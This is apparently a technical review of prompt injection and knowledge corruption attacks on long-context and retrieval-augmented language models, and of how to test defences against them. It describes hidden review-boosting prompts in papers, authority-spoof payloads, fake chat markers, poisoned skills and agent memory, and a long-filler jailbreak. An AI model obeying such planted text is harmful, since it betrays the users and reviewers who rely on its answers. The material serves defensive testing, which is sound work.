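# Prompt injection and knowledge corruption in long-context and retrieval-augmented language models: how to test for them and what the tests cost

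## How planted text reaches a language model and what it can do there

Prompt injection and knowledge corruption attack language models through the documents they receive. In a prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in a document, and the model follows it instead of the user's instructions. In a knowledge corruption attack, the third party plants a false statement, and the model repeats it as the answer. The attacker only needs to get the text into a web page, email or PDF that the model reads, which doesn't require breaking into a computer. People now use language models to search the web, summarise files, answer questions from company records and handle email, and strangers can write to most of those sources.

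### Why instructions and data arrive as one text

A language model continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the input and the answer's earlier tokens. An attacker who wants a particular answer tries to raise that product, and any token in the input can change it.

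The context is all the text that a model receives along with a request, including documents the user did not write. The user supplies some of it, such as an uploaded contract. Much of the rest comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up texts in a collection and adds them to the context before the model answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into three components: a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever turns the question and each text in the database into lists of numbers (embeddings) and returns the few texts whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The system then gives the model those texts, the question and the developer's instruction to answer the question from the texts.

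An application passes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any untrusted content to the model as one sequence of tokens. Chat systems insert special markers to show where the developer's or user's part begins, and developers train models to give some sources of instruction priority over others. This training makes a model likely to follow that priority but doesn't guarantee it. Current models enforce no robust boundary between the developer's instructions and untrusted content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C locates the fault in developers' assumptions, because they paste both into a single prompt and then treat the response as if such a boundary existed.

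Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for a name. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, so the NCSC warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be (Computer Weekly, *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*).

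Training has still helped a good deal. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), the fixed attacks in early benchmarks (texts written in advance and never revised) had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Attacks taken from a public contest between human attackers now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But when the researchers had a group of cooperating AI agents repeatedly revise the planted text, the attack still succeeded against the most robust models they tested, though they had switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models.

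### An order and a falsehood

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first the attacker was the user, who typed something that made an application drop its task or reveal its developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) coined "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker places in data the model is likely to retrieve, and they demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. Most security researchers now use "prompt injection" to mean the indirect kind. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, define prompt injections as instructions that a third party inserts into the data or environment an AI model processes, against the interests of the user or the model's owner.

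Greshake and colleagues listed several ways to get planted text into a model's input. An attacker can put the text on a web page and promote it with search-engine tricks, or add it to a public code repository, then wait for it to be retrieved. Bing Chat's browser sidebar could read the page a user had open, and text on that page affected the model even when the user could not see it. An attacker can also email the text to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick users into pasting it themselves. A short first instruction may only tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

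The effect of planted text depends on what the application lets the model do. If the model only summarises, the text can make the summary slanted or false. An assistant that can read and send email could leak private messages or forward the planted text to new victims, as a computer worm does. Greshake and colleagues also considered fraud, denial of service, and persistence, where the system copies the injection into its long-term memory and reads it again in later sessions.

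Zou and colleagues introduced knowledge corruption as an attack on RAG. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the database so that the model gives that answer to that question. In their running example, a user asks who the chief executive of OpenAI is, and the attacker wants the model to name Apple's Tim Cook.

Both attacks can target this question on this system and give the user the same wrong answer. In a prompt injection, the attacker's page contains an instruction to reply with Tim Cook's name when this question comes up. In knowledge corruption, the page looks like a news item reporting that Tim Cook has taken over at OpenAI, and it contains no instruction.

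A model that ignored every command in retrieved text would still repeat false statements planted there, because the developer gave it the job of answering from that text. Zou and colleagues add that detectors catch injected instructions with few errors, but a false statement contains no command to detect. The distinction between commands and false statements is less clear when a system can act. If a planted note falsely says that a supplier has changed its bank account, an assistant that pays invoices may send money to the new account.

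Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though the two are often reported together. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model's safeguards, for instance to obtain advice on robbing a bank. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the action the attacker wants may be harmless in itself. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' test scenarios, a user books a tutoring session and the planted text gets the model to make an entry in a health-tracking tool. A model trained to refuse harmful requests would not necessarily refuse that one, so a good score on jailbreak tests is weak evidence of resistance to injection.

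In training-data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, planting text in the material a developer uses to train a model. The effect ends up in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard to do when the model comes from a company such as Meta or Google. Prompt injection and knowledge corruption do not change the weights, so deleting the planted page should remove its effect from the next answer, unless the system has already stored a copy.

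### The parts of an attacked context

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashRT*, use a notation that fits both attacks. Let I_s be the developer's task instruction, C the clean context and I_u the user's input. The attacker inserts an adversarial text T somewhere in C, which leaves a left part C_l before the insertion and a right part C_r after it. With ‖ for "joined end to end", the contaminated context is

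C′ = C_l ‖ T ‖ C_r

and the model receives I_s ‖ C′ ‖ I_u. The insertion point can be anywhere, so either part may be empty. The adversarial text has an inner structure as well:

T = prefix ‖ payload ‖ suffix

The payload contains the instruction or the false claim. Attackers usually write it by hand and then leave it fixed. A simple attack may consist of the payload alone. The prefix and suffix are meant to make the payload more effective. In the stronger methods, a search program chooses them token by token, and the result need not make sense to a human reader.

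The target output, written Ŷ, is what the attacker wants the model to produce. It can be a sentence, a name or a tool call. The attacker looks for the T that makes Ŷ as probable as possible, given the rest of the input. Search programs do this by minimizing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Wang and colleagues assume that T is much shorter than the rest of the context. This is realistic, since T might be one bad passage among many retrieved ones or one bad sentence in a long paper.

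### Who can see inside the model

How well anyone can search for T depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, a tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how changing each token would alter the probability of the target output. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read the outputs.

Anyone with the hardware has white-box access to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. This includes models built to resist these attacks, such as the Meta-SecAlign family. Model providers have white-box access to their own products, and Wang and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has run optimisation-based tests on its proprietary Gemini models. A company that rents a model through an API, a paid connection to the provider's servers, has only black-box access, even if it is responsible for the finished application.

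A real attacker may know less than any of these testers, since someone who edits a web page often cannot tell which model will process it. Security engineers still prefer to test against a well-informed attacker, because weights get published and outsiders guess design details. They follow the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

Readers of test reports should check which part of the system a term like "white-box" applies to. In *PoisonedRAG*, it means that the attacker has the retriever's parameters. The attacker in that work never has access to the language model, even to send it questions.

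### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

The best-documented case outside the laboratory comes from academic publishing. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, contained hidden instructions to AI tools. The lead authors belonged to 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, set in white type or tiny fonts, and asked for a favourable review. The authors hoped that some reviewers would upload the PDF to a chatbot and ask for an assessment. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the idea may have spread from a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia scientist suggested hiding guidance for AI reviewers.

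In the notation above, the paper's own text supplies C_l and C_r, the reviewer's request is I_u, the hidden line is T and the favourable review is the target output. The authors did not know which model or request they would face, but they could make a fair guess at both.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers and sorted their payloads into four types. Ten contained a demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The remaining three contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise at length and only minor, easily fixed weaknesses. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, because authors could hide a line in the version they submit and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

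At the time, Lin's searches found no hidden prompts in published journals or on four other preprint servers, but cases have since been reported in a journal and on SSRN, one of the servers Lin had searched. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a hidden prompt in a published biomechanics paper. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, has since retracted the paper and said that it had breached editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch also describes the SSRN preprint, in which a text box in a figure held an instruction in the exact colour of the graph. The journal version of that preprint lacks the text box.

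A Waseda University professor whose paper contained one of these lines told Nikkei Asia that it was a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. Lin rightly doubts this explanation. The lines asked for praise, whereas a trap for lazy reviewers would ask for something that exposes the use of AI without benefiting the author, such as a review of a different paper.

It is less clear whether these prompts worked. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) added one of the prompts found in the preprints to two papers that a conference had rejected, and had GPT-4o review each version five times. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. An effect would have been hard to detect, because the test used only two papers and GPT-4o already rated both at about 8 without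 the prompt. The same team then wrote its own prompts, with tags designed to catch the model's attention, and tried them on 26 rejected papers. These generally succeeded, though on models from other companies success depended heavily on using the right tags. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises other controlled studies, which also found that hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of reported weaknesses. The prompts in the preprints look like weak versions of an attack that works when the prompts are written more carefully.

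Conference organisers have since used the technique themselves to detect AI use in real peer reviews. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid text in the papers it sent out for review, telling any AI to include telltale phrases, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers linked violations of their rules on AI use to 398 reviewers and rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set a similar trap later that year. One of its reviewers at first rejected a paper because he assumed the authors had planted the text, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026).

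So models do act on planted text in ordinary use, at least when the request is as harmless as including a certain phrase. The 398 does not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many ICML reviewers gave a paper to a chatbot and got back a review without the phrases.

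## Why long inputs and retrieval enlarge the risk

Long inputs and retrieval can help an attacker in four ways. More strangers can put text in the context. The planted text is a small part of what the model reads, so people and filters can easily miss it. Its position can change how much it affects the answer. Researchers have built and tested most defences on short inputs, often a few hundred words. The evidence for these four effects is uneven. Length badly weakens some defences, but undefended models follow planted text about as often in a long passage as in a short one.

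### More strangers per request

Suppose a retriever puts k texts in the context, and each has a probability p of containing planted text. If the texts are independent, so that one bad text does not change the odds for the others, the chance that all k are clean is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one bad text is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each retrieved text has an independent 1% chance of being planted, a system that retrieves 5 texts has a 4.9% chance of receiving at least one planted text. With 10 texts the chance is 9.6%, and with 50 it is 39.5%. The chance of harm is lower than the chance of exposure because the model does not always follow planted text.

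In practice, planted texts are not independent. An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question will often plant several texts about it, and the retriever will return them together. Planted texts also cluster by website. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 7,216 injections in the bodies of 5,325 web pages from only 403 hosts. It reports another 7,887 in response headers, which servers send before the page and browsers do not display.

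For a given p, clustering lowers the chance of exposure. In the extreme case, the system retrieves only planted texts for 1% of questions and none for the other 99%, so the chance stays at 1% however many texts it retrieves. Without the independence assumption, we know only that the chance lies between p and kp. We also can't get p from the web counts, because it depends on what a particular retriever returns for the questions its users ask.

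Here k is the number of texts from different writers, regardless of length. A 50-page paper counts as one text, while a short email thread may contain texts from a dozen people, any of whom could plant something. This part of the risk therefore comes more from retrieval than from length, although larger context windows let developers retrieve more.

### A small part of a long input

In one task from *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), a study of defences, the planted text is typically 18 words long, about a fifth of an input of about 83 words. In a 4,000-word document, the same text would make up less than half a percent. The extra length could help the attacker, because a filter has far more harmless text to search, or hurt the attacker, because the model has far more relevant text to work from.

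Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, built a dataset that can separate these effects. They started from question-answering cases in which a short passage contains the answer and an injected instruction tells the model to do something else. For each case, GPT-5.4-mini found the sentence with the answer, then expanded the text before and after it to 1,500–2,000 words each without giving the answer away. Of 900 cases, 694 passed their checks. The long versions, called LC-Inj-SQuAD, average 4,032 words, and each is paired with a short version that has the same question and answer.

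With no defence, input length made little difference to attack success. The average success rate across five fixed attacks went from 87.2% to 87.4% on Llama-3.2-3B, from 70.5% to 75.5% on Llama-3.1-70B, and from 76.5% to 73.5% on Qwen3-30B. Developers train models to find one relevant sentence in a long document, and the same ability seems to help models find a planted sentence.

Coding agents give a similar result. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted the same instruction in different files and messages, and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. Across 15 files from the coding tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.4 tended to obey the instruction less often in longer files, but the link was not significant (rank correlation −0.34, p = 0.22). This is weak evidence that length has no effect, because with 15 files a correlation has to reach about 0.5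 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

Longer tasks were harder to attack too. Guo and colleagues combined small coding tasks into bigger ones, and the attack success rate fell from 23.8% for single tasks to 12.2% for combinations of two or three and 10.7% for four or five. *Divide and Inject* (2026) padded an attack on agents with 2,000 to 16,000 tokens of filler, and success peaked at 8,000. None of these results suggests that adding text steadily makes an undefended model easier to hijack.

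### Defences built for short inputs

Most published tests of defences use inputs much shorter than a contract or a research paper. Phan and colleagues put the usual context at 100 to 300 words. The median input length in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* ranges from 82 words for one task to 330 for another. *Overflip* (2026), a study of guardrail models (classifiers that screen inputs for attacks), kept its starting prompts under 512 tokens to fit the classifiers' context windows.

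*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks and defences on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. In its four tasks, the model reviews a research paper, screens a résumé against a job description, reviews a code change, or summarises an email thread and drafts a reply. The attacker wants, respectively, a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9, a verdict that the candidate is qualified, approval of the code, or a link of the attacker's choosing in the summary. For each task, GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents piece by piece. The researchers also ran the tests on real documents, including rejected conference papers and emails from the Enron archive.

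They tried six fixed attacks on eight models, most of them small open-weight ones. Five of the attacks were already well known. The simplest just states the instruction, and the "Combined attack" combines several tricks. They devised the sixth, "authority spoof", themselves. Its text is written to look like a message from someone in charge, such as a conference chair or a hiring manager, and says that the decision has already been made. The version for paper review also falsely says that the paper has won awards, so it is partly an injected instruction and partly a false statement.

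Authority spoof was the most successful attack in almost every case. Against GPT-4.1, the Combined attack succeeded on 60% of papers, 29% of résumés and 2% of emails, while authority spoof succeeded on 79%, 98% and 68%. In code review, the attacks have to be compared with a baseline, because GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the changes with no attack present. The Combined attack raised that to 41% and authority spoof to 86%. Real documents gave similar results, except that authority spoof worked on only 42% of real résumés.

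GPT-5.6, a more recent model, gave the favourable verdict sought by authority spoof 61% of the time on average, compared with 8% with no attack. Guo and colleagues found much lower success rates with their fixed instruction, which worked on GPT-5.6 agents in 0.6% of coding cases and in none of their other tests. But they were trying to make agents take actions such as deleting files or sending money, while authority spoof uses invented reasons to get a favourable verdict in a task where the model has to give some verdict anyway. Liu and colleagues don't report a short-document result for GPT-5.6, so it is unclear whether length contributed to the 61% rate.

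Liu and colleagues' evidence on length comes from testing three defences on their own benchmark and on three with shorter inputs: Open-Prompt-Injection, which uses ordinary language tasks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents that use tools. The first defence, Meta-SecAlign-8B, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. SecInfer uses extra computation while the model answers. PromptLocate finds and removes the planted passage after a separate detector flags an attack. The table gives attack success rates and, below them, the results of a smaller experiment on paper length.

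| Test | No defence | SecInfer | PromptLocate | Meta-SecAlign-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| InjecAgent | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AgentDojo | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LongPIBench, all four tasks | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Paper review, abstract only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Paper review, abstract and two sections | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
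| Paper review, full paper (main defence results) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

In the first four rows, Meta-SecAlign-8B seems to defend almost perfectly on short inputs and fail on long documents, and Liu and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks overestimate defences. They write that they used the same Combined attack on every benchmark, but their numbers contradict this. All the LongPIBench figures in that comparison equal the four-task averages from their main defence experiment, which used the stronger authority spoof. For Meta-SecAlign-8B, for example, the four tasks gave 1.00, 1.00, 0.40 and 0.71, which average 0.78.

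The Combined attack succeeded against undefended Llama-3.1-8B on 100% of papers and résumés, 25% of emails and 33% of code changes. The average is 0.65, almost the same as on Open-Prompt-Injection and InjecAgent. The rise from about 0.65 to 0.98 in the undefended column therefore doesn't look like an effect of length. The stronger attack may well explain it, though the tasks also differ between benchmarks. There are smaller slips too. The text gives PromptLocate a success rate of 0.74 where the table has 0.45, and the undefended email and code figures match those for a different model, Qwen3-8B.

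The experiment on paper length is a better test because it keeps the task, attack and model the same. Liu and colleagues gave the model only a paper's abstract, then the abstract with two random sections, then the whole paper. They changed the instructions slightly so that the model would judge only what it had been given.

SecInfer stopped nearly every attack on the short benchmarks, but authority spoof succeeded against it 92% of the time on the abstract alone, which is of similar size. Its collapse on LongPIBench is therefore not evidence about length. Meta-SecAlign-8B resisted every attack on the abstracts and 98% of them when two more sections were added. It broke only on the full paper, so neither the task nor the stronger attack was enough to break it.

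The attack's success rate on a full paper is uncertain. The full-paper row in this experiment's results gives 0.78 for Meta-SecAlign-8B and 0.45 for PromptLocate, but all seven figures in that row are again the four-task averages, which suggests that someone copied the wrong line. The table above uses the paper-review figures from the main defence experiment, 1.00 and 0.56. Both versions show a steep rise, and the probable correction makes it steeper. A tester who stopped at two sections would have reported a 2% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B for an attack that works most or all of the time on a full paper.

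This result covers one task and one attack, and Liu and colleagues warn that their result for the 8B model may not carry over to the larger 70B version. They suggest the effect may arise because the extra text dilutes whatever signal the defence relies on, or because it changes the relative positions of the user's instruction and the planted one. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Detectors also did poorly on the long documents, and most either flagged nearly everything or missed nearly everything.

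The paired cases of Phan and colleagues allow a fuller comparison, because they use the same questions and fixed attacks at both lengths. The "reminder" defence adds a sentence before the retrieved text that tells the model not to follow instructions in that text. The "warning" defence tells the model that the text may be malicious, and "sandwich" repeats the user's question after it. RAGDefender groups similar passages and filters out suspicious ones. MINE, Phan and colleagues' own method, keeps only the sentences most relevant to the question. The table gives average success rates in percent, with the short version first.

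| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 → 87 | 70 → 76 | 76 → 73 |
| Reminder | 90 → 85 | 43 → 81 | 71 → 71 |
| Warning | 86 → 87 | 51 → 80 | 65 → 59 |
| Sandwich | 62 → 52 | 29 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| RAGDefender | 83 → 87 | 52 → 81 | 69 → 66 |
| MINE | 0.5 → 1.6 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.7 |

Phan and colleagues say that longer contexts dilute the reminder and the warning. This fits the results on Llama-3.1-70B well, where both defences helped on short passages and did nothing on long ones. On the other two models, the reminder barely worked at either length, so longer passages could hardly weaken it, and on Qwen3-30B the warning worked slightly better on long passages. The sandwich defence remained effective on all three models, perhaps because the repeated question always comes right before the answer, however long the document is.

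The sandwich defence looked slightly safer on long inputs under a fixed attack, but a stronger attack showed that it was weaker. The researchers designed the stronger attack to defeat MINE, planting two passages that match the document's topic, one near each end, and ran it against every defence on Llama-3.1-70B. Its success rate against sandwich rose from 16% on short passages to 40% on long ones, and against MINE from 5% to 23%. MINE's settings may explain part of its rise, because it keeps 40 pieces of a long context and only five of a short one, which leaves more room for a planted piece to get through.

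Longer inputs can also make refusal training less effective. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set for testing refusals, and followed each with long, harmless text on the same topic that contained no trick wording. Harmful answers rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They fell from 58% to 54.5% on Mistral-7B, which refused less often as the text grew but also got worse at carrying out the requests. Random web-page code had much less effect than text on the topic, so length does not fully explain the increase.

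Shah and colleagues also asked whether an attacker with a fixed number of tokens should make many short attempts or fewer long ones. They used the formula for retrieved texts, with N attempts in place of k texts, and applied it to each request separately because some requests are much easier than others. With 10,000 tokens in total, the best choice was about 1,000 tokens of filler per attempt, which allows nine attempts. With 50,000 tokens, it was 10,000 tokens of filler per attempt, which allows about five.

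This is a jailbreak, not a prompt injection, and the models are old and mostly small. But like the Meta-SecAlign-8B result, it shows a model's trained behaviour failing when the input gets long.

### Why findings on position disagree

In LongPIBench, planted text worked better late in a document than early. Code review showed the largest difference, with a success rate of 53% on the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. For email the rates were 62%, 71% and 70%, but with 100 cases that difference could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues also found that planted text worked best at the end of a file or message, most clearly for GPT-4o agents using tools, where success rose from 39.5% at the start to 51.2% at the end. Shah and colleagues, however, found that a harmful request worked best at the beginning, with the filler after it.

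The haystack study reached a different result because it tested a different kind of attack. A planted instruction competes with the user's, and one near the end of the input is closer to where the model starts writing. In the haystack study, no other instruction competes with the attacker's request, so the attacker only has to avoid a refusal. Shah and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly contains harmful requests followed immediately by refusals, so a request followed by thousands of harmless words is unlike the training examples.

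The wording of the attack can also reverse the pattern. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) placed instructions at the beginning, middle and end of a code repository's README file. Agents obeyed a plain command 8%, 4% and 2% of the time, respectively. When the command was wrapped in imitation chat markers to resemble a new message, the rates were 6%, 7% and 20%. This may be because a plain command late in the file looks like more documentation, while a fake message looks most natural where the real text ends.

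An attack's position can matter even when a defence is in place. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies planting entries in an agent's long-term memory, tested five positions under spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. On one of its two measures, the attack against the model Kimi-K2.6 succeeded 6% of the time when it came before the document, 3% when it came after, and between 53% and 61% when it was inside. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern much more weakly, with rates between 3% and 8%.

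Studies of an attack's position sometimes measure different things, because for an agent "early" can mean early in a file or early in a series of actions. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that attacks worked better when the agent encountered them at an earlier step, but also when they appeared in a later field of a tool's response. Guo and colleagues tested timing by having a GPT-5.4 agent read four sources in all 24 orders. Across 1,440 runs, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the planted text first and 4.9% when it read it last, with no clear trend in between.

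In LongPIBench, position is also confounded with the type of section. For paper review, the front, middle and end are the introduction, methods and conclusion, and for résumés they are the education section, work history and a footnote. A model might weight these parts differently wherever they appeared. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that, on a networking site, nearly all the successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick came from the "About" section of a profile.

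The type of file that contains an injected instruction can matter far more than the instruction's position in the file. When Guo and colleagues planted an instruction to list every file and save the list for later collection, the GPT-5.4 agent followed it 86% of the time in a README and 19% of the time in a code file. Across all their coding attacks, moving the text from the start of a file to the end changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. Testers who plant text only in code files could therefore greatly overestimate a coding agent's safety, even if they try every position in those files.

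## Setting up the test: attacker, goal and measure of success

Before running any test cases, a tester has to decide who the attacker is, what they know, where they can insert text, what they want, and how to recognise success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the model produces the target output. The tester's decisions can affect the ASR more than the defence does. Two research groups tested the same defended model on long documents with attacks written in advance, and one measured an ASR of 0% while the other measured 100%.

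### Who can write to the system and what they know

A tester should start by listing everything the system reads and who can write to it. A single web page can have several writers, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* distinguishes content owners, users and platform operators. For example, a shop may control everything on its product page except the customer reviews.

The list should include sources that the system trusts. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections by nine properties, including whether the system's policy treats the source as trusted. In the paper's example, an email assistant trusts mail from colleagues but not outside mail, so a dishonest colleague can get past any defence that only restricts untrusted sources. The paper also describes a public demonstration with a "skill", a file of directions that users install for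 an agent. The attacker added an instruction in invisible characters to a legitimate skill about security, and the agent trusted the file because the user had chosen to install it.

Some attacks need more than one text or more than one session. In an attack on the coding agent Devin, one web page got the agent to serve its files on a local web server, and a second page got it to open that server to the internet. A test that plants one passage per case cannot find this kind of attack. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document about Albert Einstein got the assistant to store an instruction in its memory after the user replied to a question. Copilot's first summary of the document was correct, so a tester who stopped there would have recorded a failed attack.

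Test reports should state which of these they assume the attacker knows: the model, the developer's instruction, the rest of the context and the defences. Wang and colleagues usually give the attacker the model's weights, the instruction and the whole context, but an attacker who edits a web page doesn't know what else the retriever will return with it.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how much an attacker gains from knowing the context. They tuned a single prefix and suffix on 20 questions, then added them to false passages for 50 other questions. This raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 48% to 80%. When they tuned the prefix and suffix separately for each question, using its context, the ASR was 100%.

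The tester also has to decide where to put the text. The best place is the original file, so that the system extracts, splits and retrieves the text as usual. Chang and colleagues give the example of an instruction in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but an agent receives if it reads the page's code. Another system might remove comments before the text reaches the model. A tester who pastes the instruction straight into the prompt would miss this difference between the systems.

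The wording of an injected instruction deserves more of a tester's effort than its position. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) varied hidden instructions in papers that Gemini-3-Flash reviewed. Instructions at the bottom of a paper worked much better than those elsewhere, but wording had the largest effect. The strongest wording almost determined the outcome, while weaker wordings had much less obvious effects. Repeating the instruction did not steadily increase success.

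### What the attacker wants

Many benchmarks use goals that no attacker would care about, such as getting the model to name the longest river in the world. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses four realistic ones: a phishing link, an advertisement, a false notice that the user's access has run out, and a false report of a system failure. A language model wrote a version of the goal to fit each document.

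The attacker's goal determines which defences can work. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an invoice. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the planted text tells the agent to pay the invoice, and a defence that restricts the agent's actions can block the payment. In another, the text tells the agent to report a total of $50 for a $500 invoice. The agent takes no unusual action, so the same defence has nothing to block. Geng and colleagues found that many defences fail when the attacker's task matches the user's, because the attack then amounts to disinformation.

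Even a small change in the attacker's goal can affect how often an attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues tested three goals on the same code-review documents. Their Combined attack got the model to approve 79% of the changes and to make no comments on 100%, but it never got the model to make only minor comments. Their Authority spoof attack, which impersonates someone in charge, achieved each of the three goals at least 94% of the time.

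Differences like these may explain the conflicting results for Meta-SecAlign-8B, the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The table compares the two tests.

| | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| User's task | Summarise a long report | Review a paper and rate it from 1 to 9 |
| Cases | 50 | 100 |
| Fixed attack | Combined attack | Authority spoof |
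| Target output | A prepared wrong answer, word for word | A rating of 8 or 9 |
| ASR on undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 100% |
| ASR on Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 100% |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance. Document length doesn't obviously explain it either, since the reports average 8,734 words and the papers are full-length.

The 0% attack success rate is weak evidence for the defence because the attack succeeded on only 3 of 50 reports with the undefended model, and a fall from 3 to 0 could easily be due to chance.

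The target output is one likely reason the attack was so weak. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a wrong answer for each case, and the attacked model had to reproduce it exactly. They describe the answers in their two question-answering datasets as relatively short, which implies that those for the reports were longer. Longer exact targets are usually harder to reach. In the paper-review test, the target is only a single-digit rating, and the attacker accepts either of two ratings.

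Wang and colleagues' paper-review test supports this explanation. Its target output was two sentences recommending acceptance and denying that the paper had any weaknesses. A version of the Combined attack succeeded on 40% of 20 papers. In Liu and colleagues' test, the target was only a high rating, and the Combined attack succeeded on every paper with the undefended model. The papers and prompts also differed, but the stricter target is the most obvious difference.

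The wording of the attack probably matters too. A model trained to ignore orders may still treat the invented reasons in an authority spoof attack as information about the paper. Authority spoof also succeeded on 40% of emails with Meta-SecAlign-8B when the goal was to place a link in the summary, so asking for a summary does not in itself protect the model.

The input format is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. Meta-SecAlign-8B has a separate slot for untrusted text, and Liu and colleagues put the documents there. Wang and colleagues describe one template that places the document between the instruction and the question. If they did not use the separate slot, the defence should have been weaker in their test, yet their attack success rate was 0%.

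Neither group ran both attacks with both goals on the same documents, so their results don't separate the effect of an attack's wording from the effect of its goal. Until someone runs that test, neither 0% nor 100% fairly summarizes how well Meta-SecAlign-8B resists fixed attacks.

### How to recognise success

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target output appears anywhere in the response. This method, called substring matching, takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it also counts responses that only quote the target output. If a model warns the user that a web page contains an instruction to name Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive, the warning contains the name and counts as a success. Liu and colleagues' email rule has the same weakness, because a summary that warns about a suspicious link may include the link. Substring matching can also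 miss successful attacks, such as when the model gives the attacker's wrong answer in slightly different words.

These errors can make a model that reports injections to the user look worse than one that doesn't, because it is more likely to quote them. Wang and colleagues do not report checking their matches by hand.

For agents, testers can measure success by actions instead of words. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the target string appears in the arguments of an action the agent takes, so quoting it in a message does not count. But a rule that requires an exact action can be too strict, because it would count an attack as failed if the hijacked agent paid the attacker the wrong amount.

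Some goals require judgement to assess. For example, one of Liu and colleagues' goals is a review that criticises only the writing, which no list of strings can define. Testers often use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether a response meets such a goal. The judge can misread the response, and planted text quoted in the response might also influence it.

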